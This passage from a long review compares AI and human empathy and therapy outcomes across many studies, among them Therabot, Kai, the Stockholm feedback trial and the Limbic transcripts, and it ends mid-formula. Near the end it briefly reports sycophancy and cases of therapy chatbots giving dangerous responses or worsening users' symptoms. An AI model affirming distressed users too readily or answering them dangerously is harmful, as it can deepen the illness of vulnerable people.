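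### Clinicians and crisis responders against GPT-4

Howcroft and colleagues looked for comparisons based on real patients' questions, such as emails to a clinic or posts on a health forum. The human replies came from physicians, surgeons, nurses, mental health professionals and staff who handle complaints. In 14 of the 15 studies, the raters did not know who or what had written each reply; the remaining study did not mention blinding. Thirteen studies had figures that could be pooled, giving a standardised mean difference of 0.87 in AI's favour (confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20). The pool included 12 of the 13 studies that favoured AI and one that favoured dermatologists.

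An SMD is easier to picture as a contest between two replies. Suppose the scores for human replies and for AI replies each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the AI curve sits 0.87 higher. Pick one reply of each kind at random and subtract the human score from the AI score. The difference averages 0.87. Its variance is the sum of the two variances, 1 + 1, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The AI reply wins whenever the difference is above zero, and the chance of that is

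Φ(0.87/√2) = Φ(0.615) ≈ 0.73

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point z standard deviations above its average. A random AI reply therefore has about a 73% chance of outscoring a random human one, which is also the figure that Howcroft and colleagues give. The ends of the confidence interval correspond to 65% and 80%. Most of the studies used a five-point scale, on which many pairs would tie, so the conversion is only approximate.

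The average hides large differences between studies. The table applies the same formula to seven of them.

| Patients' questions | Who wrote the human replies | AI model | SMD | Chance that AI's reply scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints to a hospital | Patient relations officers | GPT-4 | 2.08 | 93% |
| Health questions on Reddit | Physicians | GPT-3.5 | 1.91 | 91% |
| Mental health questions on social media | Licensed professionals | GPT-4 | 0.97 | 75% |
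| Enquiries at an outpatient reception | Nurses | GPT-3.5, supervised by a person | 0.79 | 71% |
| Lupus | Rheumatologists | GPT-4 | 0.23 | 56% |
| Multiple sclerosis | Neurologists | GPT-3.5 | 0.15 | 54% |
| Skin conditions | Dermatologists | GPT-3.5 | −0.99 | 24% |

One of AI's widest leads was over volunteer doctors answering questions on Reddit. Raters judged 45.1% of the chatbot's replies empathic, compared with 4.6% of the doctors'. AI's narrowest lead was over neurologists, in the only study that used a validated questionnaire, the ten-item CARE scale. Most of the other studies asked raters a single question. We can't tell from one study whether the gap was narrower because the questionnaire was better or because the neurologists wrote better replies.

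All the pooled studies tested GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which OpenAI has long since replaced. The SMD was 0.51 for GPT-3.5, with a confidence interval that included zero, and 1.03 for GPT-4, but the difference between the two models could be due to chance (P = 0.16). A second review, *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (2026), pooled four studies and found an SMD of 1.02. It included some of the same experiments, so it adds little independent evidence.

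A physician answering a question about a blood test may not be trying to console anyone, so *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) compared GPT-4 with people whose only task was to respond compassionately. The researchers wrote ten short accounts of personal experiences, five happy and five unhappy. Ten people recruited online replied to them first, and the researchers kept the replies of the five whom judges most often ranked as the most compassionate. Later, five crisis responders, volunteers trained by a Toronto helpline to support callers in distress, replied to the same accounts.

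Across four experiments, 556 participants rated the replies. When they did not know the source, they rated GPT-4's replies about 0.6 points higher than the selected laypeople's on a five-point compassion scale, and 0.83 points higher than the crisis responders'. They preferred GPT-4's reply to a crisis responder's 74% of the time. AI's lead was larger for unhappy experiences than for happy ones. In the last experiment, participants knew which replies a machine had written, but they still rated AI's replies as more understanding, validating and caring. The gap was largest for caring (3.24 against 2.69).

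Raters scored AI above crisis responders, but in a supplementary comparison they found the responders' replies no more compassionate than those of the selected laypeople. *Empathy on Demand* (Bergner, Winder and Hildebrand, 2026) reports a similar result for advice to targets of online harassment. Readers rated GPT-4o above mental health professionals, by an SMD of 0.53 for taking the target's perspective and 0.80 for validating their feelings. But the professionals did little better than untrained people, and slightly worse on validation. A test on which training makes no difference probably misses much of what the training is for. The Toronto volunteers had learned to handle telephone calls, in which they can ask questions and notice a silence, but in the study they wrote a single message to a fictional person.

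### Onlookers, long replies and tired doctors

All the raters in Howcroft and colleagues' 15 studies were judging answers to other people's questions, and the answers would not affect them. In *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI*, the psychologist Mark Thornton (2026) notes that claims of superior AI empathy rest on third-party ratings like these.

AI still leads when the people receiving the replies rate them, though its lead may be smaller. Ovsyannikova and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people wrote about a situation of their own and generally found AI's replies more supportive than human ones. In one of Wenger and colleagues' studies, participants rated GPT-4o's replies to events in their own lives as 0.26 points more empathic than human replies on a seven-point scale. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026)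 cites another meta-analysis of short empathic replies, which put AI's lead at 0.55 standard deviations. By the formula above, a random AI reply has a 65% chance of being rated higher than a random human one.

AI's longer replies probably account for part of its lead. In a study of questions about plastic surgery that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed, ChatGPT's full replies outscored those of surgeons and their colleagues, but its brief replies did not reliably do so. In *Empathy AI in healthcare* (2025), a small experiment at the University of Cambridge, 30 people rated replies from ChatGPT, Claude and health professionals. Both chatbots averaged 4.1 out of 5 and the professionals 2.6, and longer replies usually scored higher. Bergner and colleagues found that AI kept its lead after they adjusted for word count, but that check used scores from GPT-4o, which may favour the way language models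 write.

Longer replies also have room for more suggestions. In Bergner and colleagues' collection, the average AI reply suggested 5.6 ways of coping with the harassment, compared with 1.3 in the average human reply. A longer list may simply be more likely to include something that suits the reader, as with the many claims that AI made in the persuasion experiments. But people may also reasonably take a long reply as a sign of effort, so length isn't purely a distortion. Wenger and colleagues found that participants thought more effort had gone into AI's replies than into human ones, even when they knew the source.

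Jeremy Howick, one of the researchers behind the meta-analysis, argues in *AI is beating doctors at empathy* (2025) that much of the blame lies with health systems, which have made doctors' communication mechanical. Doctors spend about a third of their time on paperwork and electronic records, they must follow set protocols, and at least a third of general practitioners report burnout. Howick finds it unsurprising that AI does better when doctors have to communicate like machines. On this view, doctors still have the human advantage, and better working conditions would let them use it again.

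Working conditions may well explain why AI's lead was so wide in some clinical settings. They cannot explain why GPT-4 also outscored laypeople who had no patients waiting and whom judges had picked for their compassion. Shi and colleagues report that, in earlier research, paying people to write better replies did not narrow the gap. In any case, a hospital deciding how to answer its messages will compare AI with its own doctors under their actual working conditions. Howick describes the rating tools as validated, but the review reports that 14 of the 15 studies used tools that were not.

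Thornton's explanation also applies to the laypeople and the volunteers. In an interview for the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, Thornton compares AI's replies to the average of many guesses at a cow's weight, which is usually more accurate than most of the individual guesses. A language model learns from the writing of many people who were consoling one another, and its replies resemble an average of theirs, without the clumsy remarks or lapses of attention that spoil an individual's attempt. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) reports a finding that fits this account. Someone who reads such replies every evening might tire of the template, but a single rating cannot detect that.

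Nearly all of this evidence comes from text, which is its most serious limit. Howick points out that a bot cannot hold a frightened child's hand during a painful procedure or sit in silence with someone who is dying. Such work is a large part of nursing, and ratings of messages don't measure it.

Missing nonverbal cues may matter less in a conversation than one would expect. *Listening and Mirroring* (2026) describes an experiment in which people told their experiences to an AI counsellor in virtual reality. Their ratings of its empathy depended more on whether it responded to what they had said than on whether it copied their movements. But copying someone's posture is a crude substitute for human body language, and the experiment mainly compared versions of the AI with each other. Howcroft and colleagues found no study that compared a voice-based AI system with health professionals. They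 recommend trials by telephone, which general practitioners use for 26% of their appointments.

### The same words under two labels

Most people who seek comfort know whether they are talking to a machine. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of that knowledge. In nine studies, 6,282 participants described an emotional situation and received a reply that AI had written. The researchers told some participants that a person had written it and others that AI had.

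Participants who believed that a person had replied found the message more empathic and supportive, and reported more positive feelings and fewer negative ones. The effect appeared with long and short replies, after different delays and with different language models. Participants also found a reply less empathic if they thought the supposed human had used AI. Whether a reply was labelled as human or AI mattered most when it emphasised sharing the participant's feelings and caring about them, the two parts of empathy that most people think machines lack.

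Chatbot users make the same distinction. Almost all the participants in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026) regarded AI's empathy as a simulation, and most of them thought human empathy differed in that it involves resonating with another person and caring about them. They still found some value in the simulation. One participant described fooling yourself into believing that the AI has empathy because this makes it more comforting.

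Rubin and colleagues' results may seem to contradict Ovsyannikova's, but the two groups measured different quantities. Let *a* be the amount by which AI's words outscore people's words when nobody knows the source, and let *p* be the amount that AI loses relative to people once everybody does. With honest labels, AI's lead is

lead = a − p

Ovsyannikova and colleagues ran two of their experiments both with and without labels. Against the crisis responders, AI led by 0.83 points without labels and 0.38 with them, so the penalty *p* was 0.45. Against the selected laypeople, its lead fell from 0.65 to 0.27, so *p* was 0.38. The labels more than halved AI's lead in both cases, but it stayed ahead. Rubin and colleagues used AI's words throughout, so *a* was zero and only the penalty remained. Their experiments show that people value a human source, but don't test whether people write better replies.

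Which effect is larger depends on the human replies. Ovsyannikova and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on people's own situations in which the two effects cancelled out, so participants felt equally heard by AI and by people when the labels were accurate. Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues (2026) interpret the literature the same way in *AI-Generated Empathy* and call these "two dueling effects". Their review carries some weight because its four authors include researchers from both sets of experiments.

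### Choosing a person and preferring the machine's reply

Besides the two effects, Ong and colleagues describe a paradox in which people often choose human empathy even when they rate AI's more highly. The evidence comes largely from Wenger and colleagues. In their first three studies, participants imagined themselves in situations such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. Each time, they chose between a deck of cards marked "HUMAN" and one marked "AI", then read and rated a reply that really came from the source they had picked. In the fourth study, participants described six events from their own lives and chose whether a human or AI should respond to each, knowing they would later receive real replies to two of them.

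| Study | Participants | Who wrote the human replies | Share of choices for a human | AI's lead on a seven-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 | Undergraduate research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 2 | 196 | Undergraduate research assistants | 57.8% | 0.83 |
| 3 | 195 | Selected laypeople and crisis responders | 62.1% | 0.18 |
| 4 | 148 | Online recruits, about the participant's own life | 58.4% | 0.26 |

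*The first study's lead is for overall quality, the others' for empathy. The AI replies came from GPT-4 in the third study and from GPT-4o in the others.*

Participants had a consistent but mild preference for a human. In the first and fourth studies, about a quarter of participants mostly picked AI, so people did not care only about having a human. AI's lead was much smaller against the better human writers in the third study than against the undergraduates, although the third study used replies from the older GPT-4. Against the better writers, AI had no reliable lead in how connected participants felt to the responder or how authentic the reply seemed.

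Another problem is that participants rated only the kind of reply they had just chosen, so every score for AI came from someone who had wanted AI at that moment. If they chose it for situations it suited, its ratings would be higher. Shi and colleagues tested this problem directly, and their results suggest that it matters.

Shi and colleagues also used live conversation and a much newer model. In two experiments, participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI chatbot or another participant. The researchers then assigned them to one or the other regardless of preference, told them which, and let them exchange messages for five minutes. The AI was GPT-4o in the first experiment and Claude Opus 4.6, the model from the donation experiment, in the second. The human listeners had the same instructions as the AI to be supportive, but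 no training.

People who had chosen AI and got it rated the conversation much higher than people who talked with a human did. People who had wanted a human but got AI rated its empathy about as highly as others rated a human's, although they were somewhat more satisfied. Automated scoring found the AI's messages equally empathic in both groups, so the difference seems to have come from the participants' attitudes to AI. In these conversations, only people who already wanted AI rated it more empathic than humans. But humans did no better than AI even among people who wanted a human, and the human partners were untrained strangers, which is a low standard for AI to meet.

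### Why anyone would choose the lower-rated reply

Wenger and colleagues' results only partly support a common explanation, that people value human sympathy because it takes the giver time and attention. Participants did value replies that seemed to have taken effort, usually more so when a person had written them. But they thought the AI had put in more effort, so effort alone can't explain why they turned to people.

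Perry (2026), in *Empathy as a predictive signal*, proposes that human empathy carries information about the future. When a friend listens to you for an hour, you learn that you are closer than you thought and that you can probably count on the friend again. You can't learn this from a chatbot's sympathy, however well worded it is. This would explain why people can value the same message differently depending on whether it is labeled as written by a human or an AI.

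Perry's account also suggests that people should have only a weak preference for a human who is a stranger they will never meet again, and the evidence broadly supports this. Wenger and colleagues' participants chose anonymous writers only slightly more often than AI. In Shi and colleagues' studies, between 63% and 76% of participants chose the AI over a stranger. They expected a person to be more supportive but also more judgemental, and those two beliefs best predicted their choice. Shi and colleagues asked a different group whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, without specifying that the human was a stranger. In that group, 82% were willing to choose a human and 25% an AI. This group could choose both, so the contrast is suggestive at best.

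The Jerusalem Post's *Study: Even when responses are identical, people prefer human empathy over AI* reports that participants in Rubin and colleagues' research were willing to wait days for a human reply rather than get an immediate one from a chatbot. Their willingness to wait is stronger evidence that they prefer human replies than a rating would be, but it doesn't show whether people would pay a human's wages.

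### How contact with AI changes the preference

Inzlicht, who worked on both the crisis-responder and choice experiments, expects the aversion to AI to fade with experience, according to the University of Toronto's *ChatGPT perceived to be more empathetic than human crisis responders*. Shi and colleagues found some of the first direct evidence for this when they asked participants, after the five-minute conversations, whom they would choose next time. Of those who had talked with AI, 70.1% chose AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked with a person.

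Shi and colleagues present this as a sign that using AI draws people towards it, but the group sizes they report suggest that most of the gap came from people warming to human strangers. Among participants who talked with AI, about 68% had chosen it beforehand, and that share hardly changed. Among those who talked with a person, the share choosing AI fell from about 62% to 46%, and they found the strangers far less judgemental than they had feared. Talking with AI also changed some people's views. Those who had wanted a human found AI more supportive than they had expected, while those who wanted a human and got one found that person less supportive than they had expected. Preferences based on such expectations can therefore change with experience.

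Results from a longer study favour AI more clearly. Shi and colleagues, working with ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, asked people to talk with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 participants met the requirements for the analysis. The researchers assigned some to discuss personal matters, some impersonal matters and some whatever they liked. The impersonal group served as an active control because its members used ChatGPT just as regularly but rarely discussed their feelings.

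| Topic of daily conversations | Would choose AI for personal issues, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The impersonal group hardly changed, so familiarity with ChatGPT evidently wasn't enough to cause the shift. The shift was larger among participants who received more validation, affection and expressions of empathy from the AI. Those participants also shared more problems and sought more support, so the AI's warmth may not have caused the change.

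Almost three quarters of people who had confided in ChatGPT for four weeks would still choose a human for personal issues. That share had fallen by about 10 percentage points, which is a large drop if it lasts, but Shi and colleagues did not follow participants for longer. They also recorded only what people said they would choose, not whether they confided less in friends or family.

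## Can AI do the work of a counsellor?

Someone can find a chatbot's replies warm and still be just as anxious a month later. Researchers have tracked users' symptoms in at least 20 trials of generative AI, which composes its replies instead of choosing them from a script.

Most of the programs in these trials use some form of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), in which clients learn to notice and question unhelpful thoughts and to face situations they have been avoiding. When a program does better than a waiting list, headlines often misreport it as doing better than therapists.

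### AI against no treatment

The best-known trial tested Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College had been developing since 2019. According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), 106 US adults with depression, generalised anxiety or an eating disorder had unlimited access to it for four weeks, while another 104 people with the same conditions were on a waiting list and served as the control group. For the next four weeks, Therabot stopped prompting its users, but they could still start conversations.

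After eight weeks, symptoms had fallen by an average of 51% among Therabot users with depression and 31% among those with anxiety. Concerns about weight and body image had fallen by 19% among users with eating disorders. These figures measure change since before the trial, so they include any improvement that would have happened without Therabot. However, Therabot users also improved more than the control group.

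Nicholas Jacobson, the trial's senior author, called the results comparable to those of the best outpatient cognitive therapy. But the trial had no therapist group, so he was comparing Therabot's users with patients in other studies, who may have been more or less ill and may have sought help for different reasons. The trial is good evidence that Therabot is better than waiting for treatment, but little evidence that it performs as well as a therapist. The improvement over waiting still matters to the many people who have no therapist, and three quarters of the trial's users were in no other treatment.

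A smaller trial tested whether a chatbot needs to be designed for therapy. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) assigned 147 adults to one of three groups for three weeks. One group used ChatMind, an app based on solution-focused therapy, which helps people find a small step that would improve their situation. Another talked to ordinary ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, and the third had no treatment.

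Both chatbots did better than no treatment on one depression questionnaire, with standardised mean differences of 0.47 for ChatMind and 0.44 for ChatGPT. Neither had a reliable advantage over no treatment on a second depression questionnaire, or on anxiety or well-being. ChatMind did not reliably beat ChatGPT on any measure. Only 39% of ChatMind users completed all nine sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group. The trial was too small to establish that the two chatbots were equally good, and it did not include human therapists.

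The benefit looks smaller when researchers pool the trials. In *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value*, the physician Yusuf Yesil (2026) describes a meta-analysis of 20 trials that found a standardized mean difference (SMD) of 0.21 for depression. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who used AI was less depressed than about 58% of the comparison group. A more cautious statistical method gave a confidence interval that included zero. For anxiety, the SMD was 0.14, which chance could explain. The reviewers judged only two of the trials to be at low risk of bias.

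Differences in comparison groups probably explain part of the gap between these modest averages and the more striking individual results. In *AI and Mental Health Care*, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences notes that AI tools generally do well when their users are compared with people on waiting lists, but have a mixed record against active controls. Attention and hope may therefore account for some of the benefit.

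### Kai against group therapy

The largest trial with a human comparison tested Kai, a program people use through ordinary messaging apps (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026, *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*). The researchers randomly assigned 995 distressed university students in Israel to 12 weeks of Kai, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list. Licensed psychologists led the groups in weekly 90-minute sessions. Students using Kai could message it at any hour, and the researchers encouraged them to do so at least three times a week.

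At the end, students in the Kai group had improved more on a 21-point anxiety scale than students in either of the other groups.

| Outcome | Kai compared with group therapy | Kai compared with waiting list |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (lower is better) | −2.17 | −2.15 |
| Depression (lower is better) | No reliable difference | −1.99 |
| Well-being (higher is better) | +5.72 | +9.16 |
| Post-traumatic stress | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |

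The two anxiety figures are almost identical, which reveals a problem with the benchmark. Subtracting one from the other gives the difference between group therapy and the waiting list:

−2.15 − (−2.17) = +0.02

Students who attended group therapy therefore ended up about as anxious as those on the waiting list, who had no treatment (0.02 points more anxious, by this estimate). Any program that reduced anxiety more than the waiting list did would have outperformed these groups by about as much. Kai's result is evidence that it helped anxious students, but hardly evidence that it can outperform effective therapy.

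On well-being, though, the same subtraction puts the groups 3.44 points ahead of the waiting list, and Kai did no better than the groups on depression. Weekly meetings may not suit anxiety well. In an interview for *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* (Dolan, 2026), lead author Anat Shoshani suggested that immediate help matters because anxiety builds up late at night or just before a difficult conversation. If so, Kai's advantage came from being available rather than from being better at counselling. The trial can't separate these explanations, and Kai also included journaling, guided exercises and daily check-ins.

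Kai's advantage on anxiety and well-being remained three months later, according to Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* (2026). But about 35% of each group had stopped responding by then. If the students who left the Kai group were the ones it had helped least, the follow-up results would overstate Kai's benefit.

Shoshani is also chief psychologist at Kai.ai, the company behind the program. Random assignment reduces some kinds of bias, but it doesn't prevent a favourable choice of comparison. Students reported all the outcomes themselves in questionnaires, knowing which treatment they had received. An independent team would need to repeat the trial with a human treatment that reliably reduces anxiety.

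### One person's words against a machine's

Two randomised trials compared AI more directly with individual helpers, and both misled participants about who was writing to them. This matters because expectations can change how well a treatment works. In an earlier experiment on social anxiety, patients who took an antidepressant but believed it was a placebo were less than a third as likely to respond to it as patients who knew what they were taking.

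*AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms* (2026) reports a study of 90 anxious young adults recruited in Guangzhou. Thirty had text sessions with a GPT-3.5 chatbot, thirty had text sessions with trained undergraduates, and thirty had no treatment. Both treated groups had two one-hour sessions a week for four weeks, and the researchers told both groups that their therapist was an AI.

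Anxiety fell by 3.57 points on the 21-point scale among the students' clients and by 1.94 among the chatbot's users. In the main analysis, neither group was reliably less anxious than the untreated group. The students' clients did show a reliable benefit over the untreated group when the researchers left out three people who had quit, but this result is fragile because it depends on excluding those three people.

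The participants' own ratings were clearer and favoured the students. Those who had talked with the students rated the benefit of their sessions at about 64 on a scale from 15 to 75, compared with 54 among those who had talked with the chatbot. They can't have been favouring a human, because they thought they were talking to a machine, and the students had tried to write like one. In interviews, participants described the chatbot as formulaic and said it had trouble with subtle emotions.

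The Guangzhou trial is therefore modest evidence for the performance claim, but only for an AI system now several generations old. The researchers also blocked access to the chatbot outside session times, which removed the constant availability that Shoshani thinks helped Kai.

A Stockholm trial used much newer AI. Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026), in *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, enrolled 263 adults in a nine-week online programme of self-help modules. Most received written feedback on their homework about once a week, either from one of 13 therapists, ten of them psychology students in their last term of clinical training, or from an OpenAI model (GPT-5.1 after the first weeks). To separate the effect of the feedback's actual source from the effect of what participants believed about it, the researchers told half of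 each group the truth about the source and misled the other half. Of two further groups, one did the modules without feedback and the other was on a waiting list.

According to Stockholm University's *AI or human?* (2026), average scores on a 68-point social anxiety questionnaire fell from about 40 to 28 with AI feedback and to 26 with therapists' feedback. The difference between the two was not statistically significant. Before treatment, about three in four participants expected better results from a human, but what the researchers told them about the source of their feedback made no measurable difference to their symptoms.

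This still isn't a tie, as the test that Hlynsson and colleagues planned in advance shows. They tested whether AI was non-inferior, meaning not worse by more than a margin they had judged small enough to accept. They set the margin at 0.30 standard deviations, or 3.32 points on the questionnaire. AI would pass if the whole confidence interval for its disadvantage lay below 3.32 points.

The interval ran from −3.62 to 5.91 points, so AI feedback could have left people less anxious than therapists' feedback did, or more anxious by over half a standard deviation. AI therefore failed the test, although the researchers had stopped the trial early, with 263 of the planned 480 participants. Hlynsson and colleagues suggest that the barrier to AI-supported treatment may lie in people's expectations rather than its outcomes, but the interval is too wide to support that conclusion yet.

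The feedback was also only a small part of the treatment. Everyone who received it had the same nine modules, and therapists in such programmes typically spend about 20 minutes a week on each patient. If the modules produced most of the improvement, even a large difference in the quality of the feedback might have little effect on symptoms. A counsellor who talks with someone for an hour a week has far more opportunity to help or harm them.

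### What clinicians made of the transcripts

Other researchers have asked clinicians to judge AI therapy sessions. They usually use the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, on which an expert scores how well a therapist sets an agenda, shows understanding, guides clients towards their own insights and applies CBT techniques.

The most favourable result for AI comes from Limbic, a company that sells mental health software. *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a test of the company's "Limbic Layer", which adds clinical reasoning to a general language model. In the test, 227 participants had a live session with a plain model, a model with the layer or a licensed CBT therapist. Twenty-two clinicians then rated the transcripts without knowing the source.

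According to the company's summary, the models with the Limbic Layer outscored the human therapists on every skill, and 74.3% of the AI sessions scored above the top 10% of human sessions. But the human group consisted of six clinicians who held 26 sessions between them, according to the blog post *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support LLM Performance in Psychotherapy* (2026). The top 10% is therefore about three sessions, too few to show that the models outperform the best therapists in the field.

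The blog post also includes an objection from the neuroscientist Michael Halassa that participants knew they were evaluating agents and were not seeking care. A therapist has little to address when a client doesn't have much at stake. Participants themselves rated AI and human therapists about equally.

Limbic's *Nature Medicine Study Shows AI Outperforms Therapists on Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* states that the company's team of ten researchers led the study, and names no outside funder. The announcement also reports that 51.7% of real-world users with the most exposure to the Limbic Layer recovered, compared with 32.8% of those with less. Nobody assigned users to those levels of exposure, so people who were more motivated or less ill may have completed more of the structured sessions and would have recovered more often anyway.

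An earlier comparison instead favoured the human therapist. The American Psychiatric Association's *New Research* (2025) describes a study in which 75 mental health professionals and trainees read one CBT transcript from a human therapist and one from ChatGPT-3.5. Of these readers, 29% rated the human highly effective, and fewer than 10% rated ChatGPT that way. They found ChatGPT about as good at understanding the patient's inner world but more rigid. Because they read only one transcript of each kind, the result could reflect a good human therapist as easily as a general human advantage.

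Researchers at Aarhus University avoided some of these problems by scoring 65 complete half-hour sessions, each between a chatbot and a student with mild or moderate distress (Dolan, 2026, *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*). The chatbot averaged 38.1 points out of 66, just under the 40 that usually marks adequate competence, and scored at least 40 in 30 of the sessions. Human practitioners in 18 earlier studies averaged 40.3. In the six most rigorous of those studies, their scores did not differ reliably from the chatbot's.

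The Aarhus chatbot did better than people on general skills such as empathy and validation, which fits the ratings of single replies. It did worse at identifying a client's central beliefs and adapting its techniques to the individual. The raters knew they were scoring an AI, and the human scores came from other studies with other clients, so this comparison is also rough. The variation between sessions may matter more than the average, because a client is not helped by the chatbot's good sessions with other clients.

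Even a perfect score would show only that a therapist had followed the method well. Limbic found that its added structure raised ratings by 43% over plain language models. Kuta and colleagues, however, found no sign that a structured therapy app reduced symptoms more than ordinary ChatGPT did. The products were different, so the results don't contradict each other, but they are a reason not to use competence ratings to predict recovery.

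### Whether clients form a bond with AI

Therapists have long regarded the relationship with a client as part of the treatment. They call it the therapeutic alliance, meaning the bond and shared sense of purpose between a client and whoever delivers the therapy. Clients who report a stronger alliance tend to improve more. If people could not form one with a machine, we would have a strong reason to expect human counsellors to keep an advantage.

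So far, clients report alliances with AI similar to those with people. At Dartmouth, Therabot's users reported alliances comparable to those patients report with in-person therapists. Students in the Kai trial rated the program just as warm and professional as the psychologists who led the groups. In Stockholm, whether feedback came from AI or a person made no detectable difference to the alliance, and neither did which one participants believed it came from. Some participants who received AI feedback wrote back that nobody had ever understood them so well, and that the therapist had chosen the right profession.

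These scores measure what the client perceives, which may be what matters for recovery. In the Kai trial, a one-standard-deviation difference in alliance was associated with a 0.58-standard-deviation difference in symptom improvement. But clients who are getting better for other reasons may rate the alliance more highly as a result, which would produce the same association.

Hlynsson and colleagues tried to work out whether a stronger alliance comes before an improvement in symptoms or follows it. They divided the treatment into three phases and checked whether alliance in one phase predicted symptoms in the next, and vice versa. A stronger alliance predicted fewer symptoms later, but symptoms did not predict later alliance. This supports the idea that the bond helps, although the researchers treated the analysis as exploratory. The analysis combined people who had AI feedback with people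 who had human feedback, and it could not rule out that trusting people both bond more easily and recover faster.

A questionnaire also leaves out the counsellor's side of the relationship. A human counsellor can worry about a client between sessions, notice that she has missed an appointment and call her. A client may rate a chatbot as highly as a human counsellor without knowing whether anyone would do the same for her.

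### Risk, challenge and responsibility

Counsellors do several things beyond giving warm, sensible replies. They assess whether a client may harm themselves or someone else, often from hints or from what the client avoids saying. Therabot responded to signs of suicidal thinking by showing a button for emergency services or a crisis line, and ChatMind redirected users to national helplines. These safeguards are useful, but recognising alarming words is only the start of a risk assessment. A clinician would then ask whether the person has a plan and the means to carry it out, and decide what to do.

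Counsellors also have to disagree with their clients. Somebody who is convinced that all their colleagues despise them needs help testing that belief, and agreeing with them may make things worse. Arthur Herbener, one of the Aarhus researchers, told Dolan that tests of AI therapists should account for sycophancy, the tendency to affirm users too readily. The persuasion experiments showed that language models can argue against people's opinions when instructed to. It is still uncertain whether they can judge when a distressed person needs to hear an objection and how much disagreement that person can take.

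Continuity is harder to judge. A chatbot can be available every night, and Therabot's users turned to it more at difficult times such as the middle of the night. But therapy also involves reviewing what a client tried last week, changing a plan that isn't working and noticing a slow decline, none of which can be measured by a test based on a single session.

Finally, someone has to take responsibility in a crisis. In most of these trials a person did, and the researchers had usually excluded the people most likely to have a crisis.

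| Trial | Who took part | Safeguard behind the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Therabot | Adults with a diagnosed disorder | Staff checked conversations and stood ready to step in |
| Kai | Students with mild to moderate distress | The program could refer users to people |
| Guangzhou | Young adults with no diagnosed mental illness or recent suicide attempt | Staff monitored every conversation |
| Stockholm | Adults without severe depression or significant suicide risk | A psychologist approved every message |
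| ChatMind and ChatGPT | Adults not in psychiatric treatment | Automatic safeguards only |

The psychologist in Stockholm never needed to change a message. Staff in the Therabot trial had to be ready to intervene if a user was in danger or the chatbot replied badly. Michael Heinz, the trial's first author, said they did not often have to, but he still concluded in 2025 that no generative AI was ready to work in mental health without supervision. The trials tested AI with a clinical team supervising it, whereas most people who confide in a general chatbot at home have no such team.

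Trials of this size are also likely to miss rare but serious harms. Kuta and colleagues reported no safety incidents among the 104 participants who used a chatbot. If the true risk of an incident is *p*, the chance of seeing none among *n* people is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*, or about 2.9% here. The result is therefore compatible with harm to nearly 3 in every 100 people, even among participants chosen partly because they seemed unlikely to come to harm.

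Evidence from outside the trials is more worrying but harder to interpret. *Exploring the dangers of AI in mental health care* (Wells, 2025) reports that Stanford researchers found therapy chatbots could express stigma and give dangerous responses. Psychiatric News mentions numerous reports of AI agents triggering or worsening symptoms of mental illness. Severe cases deserve attention, but nobody can calculate a rate of harm from these reports without knowing how many people use chatbots in this way and how many would have become ill anyway.

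SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes a review of 119 papers that catalogued 22 types of harm from chatbots. The reviewers concluded that it was still unclear how often problems such as false statements, bias and sycophancy occur and how they affect users. The meta-analysis that Yesil describes found that trials reported little about safety.

Human therapy can also do harm, so a fair test has to count harms on both sides. The Stockholm researchers used a questionnaire on negative effects and found no difference between AI and therapist feedback. But symptom questionnaires would miss some possible harms. For example, students who had used Kai became less likely to say they would seek traditional therapy. That is welcome if they no longer need it, but it could be dangerous for someone whose condition later becomes more serious than a chatbot can handle.

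### A trial that could settle the matter

Nobody has yet shown that skilled individual therapists get better results than current AI, or that AI matches them. To settle this, a trial would have to randomly assign people with a diagnosed disorder to a full course of either AI counselling or one-to-one sessions with experienced therapists. It would also need a third group given a credible but weaker treatment, to confirm that the therapists were helping. Without that group, equal results could mean that neither treatment helped, as could easily have happened with anxiety in the Kai trial.

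Participants would know whether they were meeting a person, so clinicians who did not know would have to assess their symptoms, and do so again at least six months later. The trial would also have to be much larger. If AI and therapists really are equally good, the number of people needed in each of those two groups for a 90% chance of demonstrating it is approximately

n = 2(1.96 + 1.28)² / m²

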